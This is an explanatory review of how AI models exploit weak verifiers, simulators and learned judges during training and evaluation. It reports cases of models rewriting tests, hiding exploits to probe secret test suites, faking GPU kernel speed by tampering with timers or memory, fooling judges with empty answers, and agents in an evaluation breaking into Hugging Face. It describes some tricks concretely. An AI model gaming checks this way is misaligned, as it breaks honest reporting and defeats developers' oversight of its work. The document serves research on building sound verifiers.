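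METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret test suite, and that in another task it extracted source code describing the expected answer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR later concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

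Long projects have more of these weak points. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents hours, lists build scripts, system libraries and writable compilers among them. On 15 of the 20 tasks that the developers audited, at least one agent attempted an exploit. Some attempts took more than 30 steps, yet attempts used only 5% to 45% of the tokens that honest work on the same task required. But none of them earned a reward, so carefully built verifiers can withstand agents that have hours to look for a weakness.

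Developers can reduce this part of the trusted base by running the program in one place and judging its output in another, much as Comparator separates building a proof from checking it. This would stop a program from passing by returning an object whose equality check always returns true, but it would not stop `return year == 2024`, which doesn't interfere with the tests.

### What training adds

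Most of the evidence so far concerns models that were already trained. To test whether the reward causes cheating, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the train puzzles. One received its reward from the original verifier and the other from the check with renamed trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored equally well on both checks. After that, its reward kept rising while its score on the stricter check levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. Because only the verifier differed between the runs, this is good evidence that a weak verifier can cause cheating, at least for one model on one type of puzzle.

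*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes cheating easy to measure. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes both a solution file and a test file. It trains on a proxy reward, which is 1 if its own version of the test passes. The true reward, which is hidden from the model, checks the arithmetic against the original problem.

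Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. One of the two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated in about 60% of its answers by changing the target to a number it could reach.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not cheated and, before starting reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that the proxy reward accepted, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. Cheating rates were still near zero when reinforcement learning began, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its answers, almost always by rewriting the test so that it passed. Llama3.1-8B still hardly cheated. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) later used the same task with demonstrations of which 10% were cheats, and a model trained only on the proxy reward also stopped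 doing the arithmetic and edited the test.

The cheating carried over to other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues tested the model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Among programs that passed the visible tests, a language model judged 3% to be cheats for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 38% after training. Most of the cheats stored expected answers, which the model had not practised in the arithmetic task.

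*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), by contrast, found little difference between training on weak tests and training on stronger ones. Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and another copy on the same tasks with a different suite of about 105 tests each. Zhang fixed the analysis in advance and repeated the comparison with five random seeds. On new tasks, the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.20 percentage points lower, and a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely according to the analysis.

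The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points. About half of the programs that passed them but failed the larger suite were wrong, and the rest reflected problems with the tests. But the share of false accepts did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model had already made the same mistakes. Results were similar for two other small models.

The type of error probably explains much of the difference. Zhang's wrong programs resemble the leap-year function without the 400-year rule. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none looked like a deliberate cheat. Rewarding one of these mistakes does little to help the model on the next task, whereas rewriting the test or listing the trains is a reusable trick, like DeepSeek's `apply?` exploit. The small models may also have been unable to find a general trick, and they were trained for only 400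 steps. Zhang therefore makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

### When tests reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out.

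The audit covered only tasks that were hard for o3, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. At least 82 of the full 500 tasks, about 16%, are flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after its second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. The flaws included tests that were too strict and tests that were too weak. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, human reviewers most often chose weak tests as the main problem. The automated review did so for 4.1%.

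There is a good argument that such false rejects could push models towards cheating. If the tests reject every correct program that the model is likely to write, honest attempts get no reward, and training can reinforce only attempts that pass in some other way. An over-strict task then resembles an ImpossibleBench task. Some observed behaviour fits this account. Khalifa and colleagues saw o4-mini cheat occasionally when it couldn't find a solution. In ImpossibleBench, letting models resubmit after failed tests raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while honest success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

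However, the SWE-bench tests are normally hidden, so a model can't easily tailor a program to them. It may do better by remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled a parameter that was in the release notes but not in the task description. Training on that task would reward memory rather than debugging, though remembering a fix isn't cheating. None of these studies trained one model on over-strict tests and another on corrected ones, so the claim that false rejects teach cheating is still a plausible guess.

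### What reduces cheating, and by how much

Several changes have sharply reduced cheating, though they work in different ways. Instructions change the model's behaviour but not the verifier. Hiding the tests makes it harder for the model to find wrong programs that pass, but the verifier still accepts them. Only better tests make the verifier reject more wrong programs.

| Change | Setting | Cheating before | Cheating after |
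|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, contest problems with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, the same SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | o3, the same SWE-bench tasks | 49% | 12% |
| Hidden tests | Models on the impossible SWE-bench tasks | 54% for GPT-5 | Near zero |
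| Penalty for tampering during training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HumanEval | 38% | 15% |

The first five rows come from Zhong and colleagues and the last from Khalifa and colleagues. Hiding the tests also made models solve fewer of the original tasks. Models solved more of them when the tests were read-only, but this stopped only the models that cheated by editing the tests. The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1 than for the OpenAI models.

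Strengthening a verifier can also greatly reduce how often a model's attacks on it succeed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) keeps the verifier in a separate environment, has one model attack it and repairs each weakness that the attacker finds. According to Rajan, this reduced the success rate of attacks by Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. At that rate, a model that makes thousands of attempts in training would still succeed many times. Repairs can also make a verifier reject correct solutions. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), a repair blocked a legitimate programming function along with the exploits, because the repair was checked only against a reference solution that didn't use that function.

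Instructions are less dependable during training than the first row suggests. When Khalifa and colleagues told a model that had already seen cheats not to modify the tests, cheating fell quickly in reinforcement learning, but so did honest work. With the stricter wording, the true reward dropped to zero. A penalty for tampering worked better and let honest performance recover. When, before training, they instead removed the 1.2% of worked solutions that were cheats, cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached 0.78, the highest of any version. They found those cheats using the true reward, which is easy to compute for an arithmetic puzzle, but for most software the tests are the closest thing to a true reward that developers have.

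## What should be expected when models are trained against simulators?

A simulator replaces an experiment with an approximate calculation. It advances time in steps, rounds numbers and uses simplified rules for friction, collisions or chemical bonds. Engineers mostly try designs for which these simplifications cause little error. A search for high scores is not limited to such designs, and may score highest on designs the simulator gets most wrong.

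A simulator's **numerical error** is the difference between the exact solution of its equations and the answer the computer calculates. Its **model error** is the difference between those equations and the world. A more careful calculation reduces only the numerical error.

### How a time step can create energy

A weight on a frictionless spring swings back and forth forever, and its energy never changes. The simplest way to simulate it, the Euler method, assumes that the weight's speed and acceleration stay constant for a short time h, and then jumps ahead by h. If x is the position, v the speed and ω a number that sets how fast the spring swings, each jump is

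new x = x + h × v

new v = v − h × ω² × x

The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x². Putting the new values into this expression gives

new energy = (1 + ω²h²) × old energy.

The factor is always greater than 1, so the simulated spring gains energy at every step. Over ten simulated seconds the energy grows as follows:

| Time step h | Slow swing (ω = 1, one swing in about 6 seconds) | Fast swing (ω = 10, about 1.6 swings a second) |
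|---|---|---|
| 0.01 s | × 1.11 | × 21,000 |
| 0.001 s | × 1.01 | × 2.7 |
| 0.0001 s | × 1.001 | × 1.11 |

A smaller step removes almost all of the energy gain for a given motion, but an optimiser can switch to a faster motion. At ω = 100, the energy still grows about 22,000-fold with the smallest step in the table. To prevent this, the engineer also has to limit how fast parts can move or choose a method that conserves energy better.

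Karl Sims ran into this problem in the 1990s, when he evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His first simulator used the Euler method, which worked well for ordinary movements. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and that the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

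### Aircraft, carbon and rocks

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs or programs by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting them. One involved numerical error. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground between one step and the next. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

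Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and his simulator gave high scores for low mechanical stress. Some solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store. Because of an ordinary coding error, these forces were recorded as zero, so the most violent landings received perfect scores. Feldt became suspicious because nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

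William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists had a well-tested formula for the forces between the atoms, but the search put all the atoms at the same point, where the formula gave a very low energy. This was model error, so calculating the formula more precisely would not have helped. After the physicists corrected the formula, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

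These errors were easy to see once someone looked at the result, but Marc Schoenauer's case required an expert. He was trying to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of controlled explosions, and his search found layouts that scored very well on a standard geological criterion. The experimenters were delighted until a specialist recognised that the layouts were impossible.

The anecdotes can't show how often this happens, because the editors chose them from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They also probably overrepresent absurd results, because subtle ones are harder to notice. A simulated robot that depends on slightly too much friction looks normal, and people may discover the error only when they build it.

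### When more search makes the result worse

Simulators are useful even though all of them are inaccurate. Suppose the true quality of designs follows a bell curve, and the simulator adds a random error half as large as the typical difference in quality between designs. The highest score will usually be somewhat too high, but the design that received it will still be good, and trying more designs will give a better one.

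Now suppose that one design in 10,000 also triggers a flaw and gets a perfect score regardless of its quality. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average design:

| Designs tried | Quality of the winner without the flaw | Chance that a flawed score wins | Average quality of the winner with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 1% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |
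| 100,000 | 3.9 | More than 99.9% | 0.0 |

With the flaw, the results improve at first and then collapse, while the winning score keeps rising. The typical size of a simulator's error is therefore a poor guide to whether it will remain reliable under a large search. The size of its worst errors and how easily the search can reach them matter more.

### Closing numerical leaks in mathematics

AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, has a language model rewrite programs, runs each program to score it and builds on the best ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). These problems don't involve the physical world, so errors in modelling it could not mislead the search as they did Punch's. But computers often calculate the scores approximately, and the researchers observed what they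 call a "cheating phenomenon".

In the first problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a function that overlaps strongly with shifted copies of itself. The score was the smallest overlap over a range of shifts, divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and every time it eventually found a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration to get an impossibly high score.

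In a simple version of the trick, the scorer estimates the area under a function by reading its height at 100 evenly spaced points. A function that is close to zero at those points and high between them seems to have almost no area. The score divides by the square of that area, so it can be enormous. Using 1,000 points exposes this function, but a more irregular one can be close to zero at those points too.

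Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width. The area is then exactly the sum of each step's height times its width. The overlap changes linearly between shifts by a whole number of steps, so its smallest value occurs at one of those shifts, and the scorer can check them all. The only remaining error comes from rounding. Good solutions are still possible under this restriction. On a related problem, a function with 50,000 steps raised the best known lower bound from about 0.902 to 0.961.

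Tolerances also create loopholes. In a blog post copied at neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the paper's authors, describes a search for polygons in which each corner is the same distance from four others. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Such a verifier can accept corners crowded into almost the same spot, because all the distances between them are close to zero.

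Exact fractions can replace rounded numbers in some problems. For one such problem, the researchers compared a fast, "leaky" verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. Another remedy, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound guaranteed to contain the true value. If two spheres must be at least 2 apart and the calculated distance lies between 1.9999 and 2.0001, they may be too close, so the verifier rejects the arrangement.

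Such a verifier can be as strict as Lean about a numerical claim, provided its code is correct, but it needs more computing and rejects some correct answers. For example, AlphaEvolve found a shape that can pass through a three-dimensional corridor with two turns. The researchers estimate its volume at 1.84, but their rigorous check guarantees only 1.81. In a problem about points and lines, they avoided rounding by using only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes, which excludes some arrangements that might be better.

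A search can use a fast verifier that has loopholes and leave the strict check for the end. This protects the final claim, but the search may use most of its compute on false solutions. Sometimes the strict final check is missing too. AlphaEvolve's new "spherical designs", sets of points on a sphere over which certain functions have the same average as over the whole sphere, passed with an error below 0.00000001. Georgiev and colleagues call them candidates and leave the proof that exact solutions exist nearby to future work.

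### Fast programs that did nothing

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. It is unrelated to Lean's kernel. Searches for faster GPU kernels test them on a real chip rather than a simulated one, but the test harness measures speed under artificial conditions, which can be as misleading as a simulation.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had written kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user noticed that the system had exploited a memory flaw to avoid the correctness check in some of them. The company confirmed this and apologised, according to its statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. *Kernel Contracts* (2026)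 summarises a follow-up paper from Sakana AI, which found kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Excluding the contaminated tasks reduced the average speed-up on a set of 200 tasks from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

*Kevin* (2025) documents a memory flaw in KernelBench, the benchmark behind those tasks. The harness first ran a reference program to get the correct answer and then ran the kernel under test, which could receive the same memory with the answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass and run fast. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that did nothing among the common cheats. Kevin's developers were using KernelBench for reinforcement learning, so they changed the harness to run the tested kernel before the reference.

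Some wrong kernels passed without any such trick. KernelBench did not vary the shape or memory layout of its inputs, and it accepted a kernel whose parallel threads could interfere with each other. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31%.

Timing is another weak point. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA ran AI agents on 235 optimisation problems and flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some submissions saved the answer during the correctness check and copied it during the timed runs. Others moved the work to a queue that the timer didn't measure, or replaced the function that reads the timer. In one case, the chip recorded a sequence of operations for later replay but left out the calculation. The recording run produced the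 right answer and passed the check, but the timed replays did no work.

Lin and colleagues also use physics to detect false measurements. A chip can perform only so many operations and move only so much data per second, so each task has a minimum running time:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second).

NVIDIA's B200 chip can move 8 terabytes per second to and from its main memory, so a task that has to move 8 gigabytes takes at least a millisecond. If the harness measures a shorter time, either the measurement or the calculated limit is wrong, and someone has to investigate. This test works even if nobody knows what the trick was. A check on total energy could expose Sims's twitching creatures in the same way.

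However, a limit of this kind catches a cheat only when the reported result is better than the limit allows. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time, so a cheat could make it appear another five times faster without violating the limit. Their harness therefore also uses fresh inputs, changes memory addresses between runs and has a language model inspect the code. It forbids parallel queues, which blocks one cheat but also excludes some legitimate optimisations.

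Even an accurate measurement can mislead if the test conditions differ from normal use. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) argues that testing a single kernel on its own can't fully show how the kernel will behave inside a complete AI framework. It runs each kernel within the framework and keeps the timer and the accuracy check in separate processes that the kernel can't reach. Testing in conditions closer to actual use is possible here because the framework is software and the chip is available.

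### Randomised simulators

Testing a robot or a new material under real conditions is much more expensive. Engineers often try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality with domain randomisation. They vary uncertain properties such as friction or weight between simulated runs, so that a controller can't rely on one exact value.

Imagine a robot that moves faster the harder it pushes against the floor, but slips if the push exceeds the floor's grip. Its reward equals its push, or zero if it slips. In a simulator with the grip fixed at 0.8, the best push is 0.8, which makes the robot slip on a real floor with a grip of 0.6. If the simulator instead draws the grip uniformly at random from 0.5 to 0.9, the best push is 0.5. The robot is then slower than it could be on the real floor, but it doesn't slip.

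A wider range doesn't always make the robot safer. If the grip varies from 0.2 to 0.9, the push with the highest average reward is 0.45, and the robot slips on 36% of the simulated floors. A push that is safe on every floor would be too slow to earn as much reward on average. Training for the worst case would prevent these falls but make the robot very cautious. Neither method prepares the robot for a carpet that bunches up underfoot if every simulated floor is rigid.

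Two anecdotes from Lehman and colleagues provide some evidence about randomisation, although neither involves a robot. In one, neural networks had to learn which objects were edible. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, so networks evolved that ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating. Randomising the order solved the problem completely.

In the other, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed those that reproduced faster than their parents. The test inputs never changed, and the organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they encountered them. Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction only some of the time,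 so some passed the test by chance and reproduced faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction in the normal environment and removing any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors there.

Randomisation thus worked when the exploit depended on one fixed regularity, but it was only a partial remedy when the search could adapt to the randomness. Using independently written simulators has a similar limit. If two simulators each have a flaw that one design in 10,000 triggers, and the flaws are unrelated, only one design in 100 million triggers both. But simulators often use the same formulas and so share the same model error, much as lean4lean shared a bug with the official Lean kernel. If the search maximises the simulators' average score, a huge false gain in one can also outweigh a poor result in the other, so it is safer to maximise the lowest score.

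### Back to the world

Lean's developers can recognise a proof of False without running a physical experiment. But a simulator with the wrong friction may be internally consistent, and no calculation within it will reveal the mistake. To find it, someone has to build the robot or synthesise the molecule and measure the result.

A few such tests can be enough to find a good design after a moderate search. In the earlier example, 10,000 designs include on average one with a false perfect score, so an engineer who builds the top 20 will almost certainly find good ones. A million designs include about 100 with false perfect scores, so all 20 prototypes will probably fail. The failures may reveal the flaw, and the engineer can then correct the simulator and search again, as Punch's physicists did once before they gave up.

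## What should be expected when models are trained against learned judges?

An engineer can check a robot simulator by building the robot and testing it, but a developer has to check a learned judge against the people whose verdicts it imitates. Developers use learned judges because those people can't grade every output, so people can check only some of a judge's verdicts.

### Why soundness has no exact meaning

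Developers build a learned judge by collecting examples in which people graded an answer or chose the better of two, then training a model until it predicts most of those verdicts. A proof of False shows beyond dispute that a proof checker is broken, but there is no equivalent for a learned judge.

Experts sometimes disagree about whether an answer is right, which makes it hard to define a sound judge as one that never accepts an answer experts would reject. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs that people marked as right or wrong, estimates the accuracy of its human graders at 90.4%, based on proofs that two people marked.

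Even if all experts agreed, the examples they graded would train the judge only on similar answers. A judge makes some errors on every kind of answer, but training moves the model towards the answers that the judge overrates, and these are often unlike anything people graded. A standard accuracy test can't reveal this if its answers come from the same source as the graded examples. A judge that grades 95% of the test answers correctly may be wrong about most of what the model writes a thousand training steps later.

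### Proxy score and true quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" judge in place of human graders to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" judges on its choices, then optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

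They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point. In best-of-N sampling, where the search returns the highest-scoring of N outputs, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. These formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The values of α and β differ between the two methods and can depend on the judge. α describes how fast true quality improves at first, and it is lower than the early slope of the proxy score because every high score is partly due to luck. Ordinary random errors alone would slow the improvement but not reverse it, as in the simulator example without the flaw.

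The decline comes from β, which Gao and colleagues mostly attribute to answers unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training examples, a judge may keep rewarding length even after it stops helping. Larger judges had a smaller β.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N sampling gives these results:

| N | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
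|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning moved the model further from its starting point for the same improvement, so the distance d can't be used to compare the two methods. Penalizing this distance had only the same effect as stopping training earlier.

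In the ideal case of a yes-or-no reward, training leaves the ratio of wrongly accepted to correctly accepted outputs unchanged on each problem. A graded score instead gives the most weight to the highest-scoring outputs, including those the judge overrates most.

Gao and colleagues tested models that were not capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that are. Their gold judge was itself a model, so the experiment did not measure any difference between its verdicts and what people want.

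### What later work changed

Some training methods use people's comparisons directly, without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods still overoptimise, and that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits them well.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for how the amount of human feedback affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve:

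gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. The limit from K exists because a model can't choose better responses without moving away from its starting point. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nobody has any information about the others. Training therefore amounts to picking the best of about 2pM candidates, and the best of n draws from a bell curve grows only like the square root of log n.

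The second limit rises very slowly with more feedback, by only 38% when pM goes from 1,000 to a million. The formula also implies that developers should let K grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, with up to 300,000 comparisons and judges of up to 4 billion parameters. The relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation. In their theory, the gain can also level off instead of falling if the judge is well designed. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw is therefore not inevitable, but avoiding it requires a judge that doesn't overrate unfamiliar answers.

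### Answers with no content

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, discovered when a training run collapsed. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them, even though it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched.

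The researchers then gave ten such empty responses to several judges. These are the rates of false accepts on a set of questions from many subjects:

| Judge | Average over the ten responses | Most successful response |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

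These judges came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But even a low rate of accepting empty responses can matter in training, because an empty response earns more reward on average whenever the judge accepts it more often than the model's honest attempts. At a 4% acceptance rate, this would happen on questions the model almost never gets right, but not on easy ones.

A deliberate search finds stronger attacks. Gupta and Joshi describe a search for tokens in the judge's own output distribution that raised the false-accept rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They treat this as an upper bound because more realistic additions to an answer succeeded only 27.5% to 58% of the time against judges based on Llama, and at most 23% of the time against those based on Qwen and Gemma.

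### A more accurate judge can be a worse reward

When a mathematics problem has a known final answer, developers can check a model's answer against it using hand-written rules instead of a learned judge. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers, including the math-verify program that Ray fuzzed. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average. A rule might fail to match 180 minutes with 3 hours. The verifiers also rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models.

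Huang and colleagues added a small language model to a rule-based verifier to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected. Training with this combination raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six mathematics benchmarks to 57.3, compared with 55.0 for training with rules alone. A judge with loopholes can thus be useful if the model being trained doesn't find them.

After the small judge was trained specifically for this task, the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73% on a fixed set of answers, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%. But after about 450 steps of reinforcement learning against this judge, the reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model had learned to write a single character such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish. GPT-4o can be fooled by similar tricks, but accuracy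 on the separate benchmarks also collapsed, which supports its assessment.

The extra training made the judge easier to attack. A false assurance of correctness placed before an answer fooled the judge 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most about 1% of attacks of the main types. When xVerify-3B supplied the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

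However, one successful training run doesn't show that a judge is safe. The original small judge accepted 23.6% of answers made of empty symbols, but the model being trained never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to find the trick. Attack rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Zhao and colleagues got Qwen2.5-72B to accept a lone colon on 49% of questions, while the same model accepted Huang and colleagues' empty symbols only 0.4% of the time. The two studies used different questions and prompts, so a measured rate describes a judge in one particular set-up.

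### Rubrics

Many tasks have no final answer to check, so developers often write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judge decides which criteria a response meets. If a medical answer can earn 3 points for the right diagnosis, 2 for covering side effects and 1 for clear language, a response that meets only the first two criteria gets a reward of 5/6.

A model can exploit what the rubric leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes models that meet a rubric's literal requirements while the overall quality of their answers declines. A model can also exploit the judge's mistakes about individual criteria, which *Eat Your Precision* (2026) treats as another form of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions models that wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

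*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. The bias might favour length, flattery or confident self-praise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias instead of the quality.

To detect hacking, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger model from a different family grade the same responses every 20 training steps. If one judge is always harsher by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests hacking. But if both judges overrate long answers, both scores can rise together while quality falls. This is a serious weakness because judges tend to make the same mistakes. According to Gupta and Joshi, nine of the strongest models together provide only about two independent votes.

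Style can account for much of the apparent progress of a model trained against a learned judge. Gupta and Joshi report on a model trained against a judge that scores each step of an argument. When researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

### Grading proofs written in English

Informal proofs allow the closest comparison with Lean, because the subject is still mathematics and only the verifier is weaker. Nobody has to translate the theorem into Lean, so translation errors can't arise. But a learned judge has to check every step instead of Lean's kernel.

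GPT-5 correctly judged 89.3% of the proofs in a test set from *The Open Proof Corpus*, close to the human figure. That accuracy is impressive for grading but poor for search, because a judge that accepts one flawed proof in ten has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten flawed proofs if its errors are independent.

Judges do worse when they also have to locate and explain the errors. On *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the best model scored 65.1 out of 100 by this stricter measure, and several models accepted far too many flawed proofs. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes judges that identified a student's key error but still gave too many points.

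A rubric can make a learned judge grade less accurately. In one case from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a person gave a flawed proof 2 points out of 7. Without a rubric, the automatic grader averaged 1.94 over 16 attempts. With a rubric, it gave full marks for every item because the proof contained text resembling each one. The study found this mainly in small models, while the strongest models used the rubric only as extra information.

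### Training the prover and the judge together

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to build a judge strict enough to train and search against. Mathematicians graded sample proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if fatally flawed. The judge, a language model, learned to list a proof's faults and then grade it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and the mathematicians' grade.

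This reward also had a loophole, because a verifier that correctly gave a bad proof 0 received the full reward even if it had invented the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average score the meta-verifier gave the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier had been trained to raise that score, and the accuracy of its grades didn't change.

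The prover then trained on the verifier's grades. About a quarter of its reward depended on how well it assessed its own proof, so it received more reward for admitting an error than for claiming that a flawed proof was correct.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find and the verifier needed new examples. The team produced them by running many analyses of each new proof and using the meta-verifier to check any faults they reported. A proof with no confirmed faults counted as correct. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human grading entirely. A flawed proof can enter the verifier's training data as a correct example if the verifier never notices the error, although in spot checks the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

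For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. A flawed proof will pass every time if the verifier never detects its error. If it has a 50% chance of passing each independent check, it will practically never pass all 64. At 90%, it will pass all of them about once in 850 attempts. The search can produce about 8,000 proofs per problem, so if all of them were flawed and had that 90% chance, around nine would pass.

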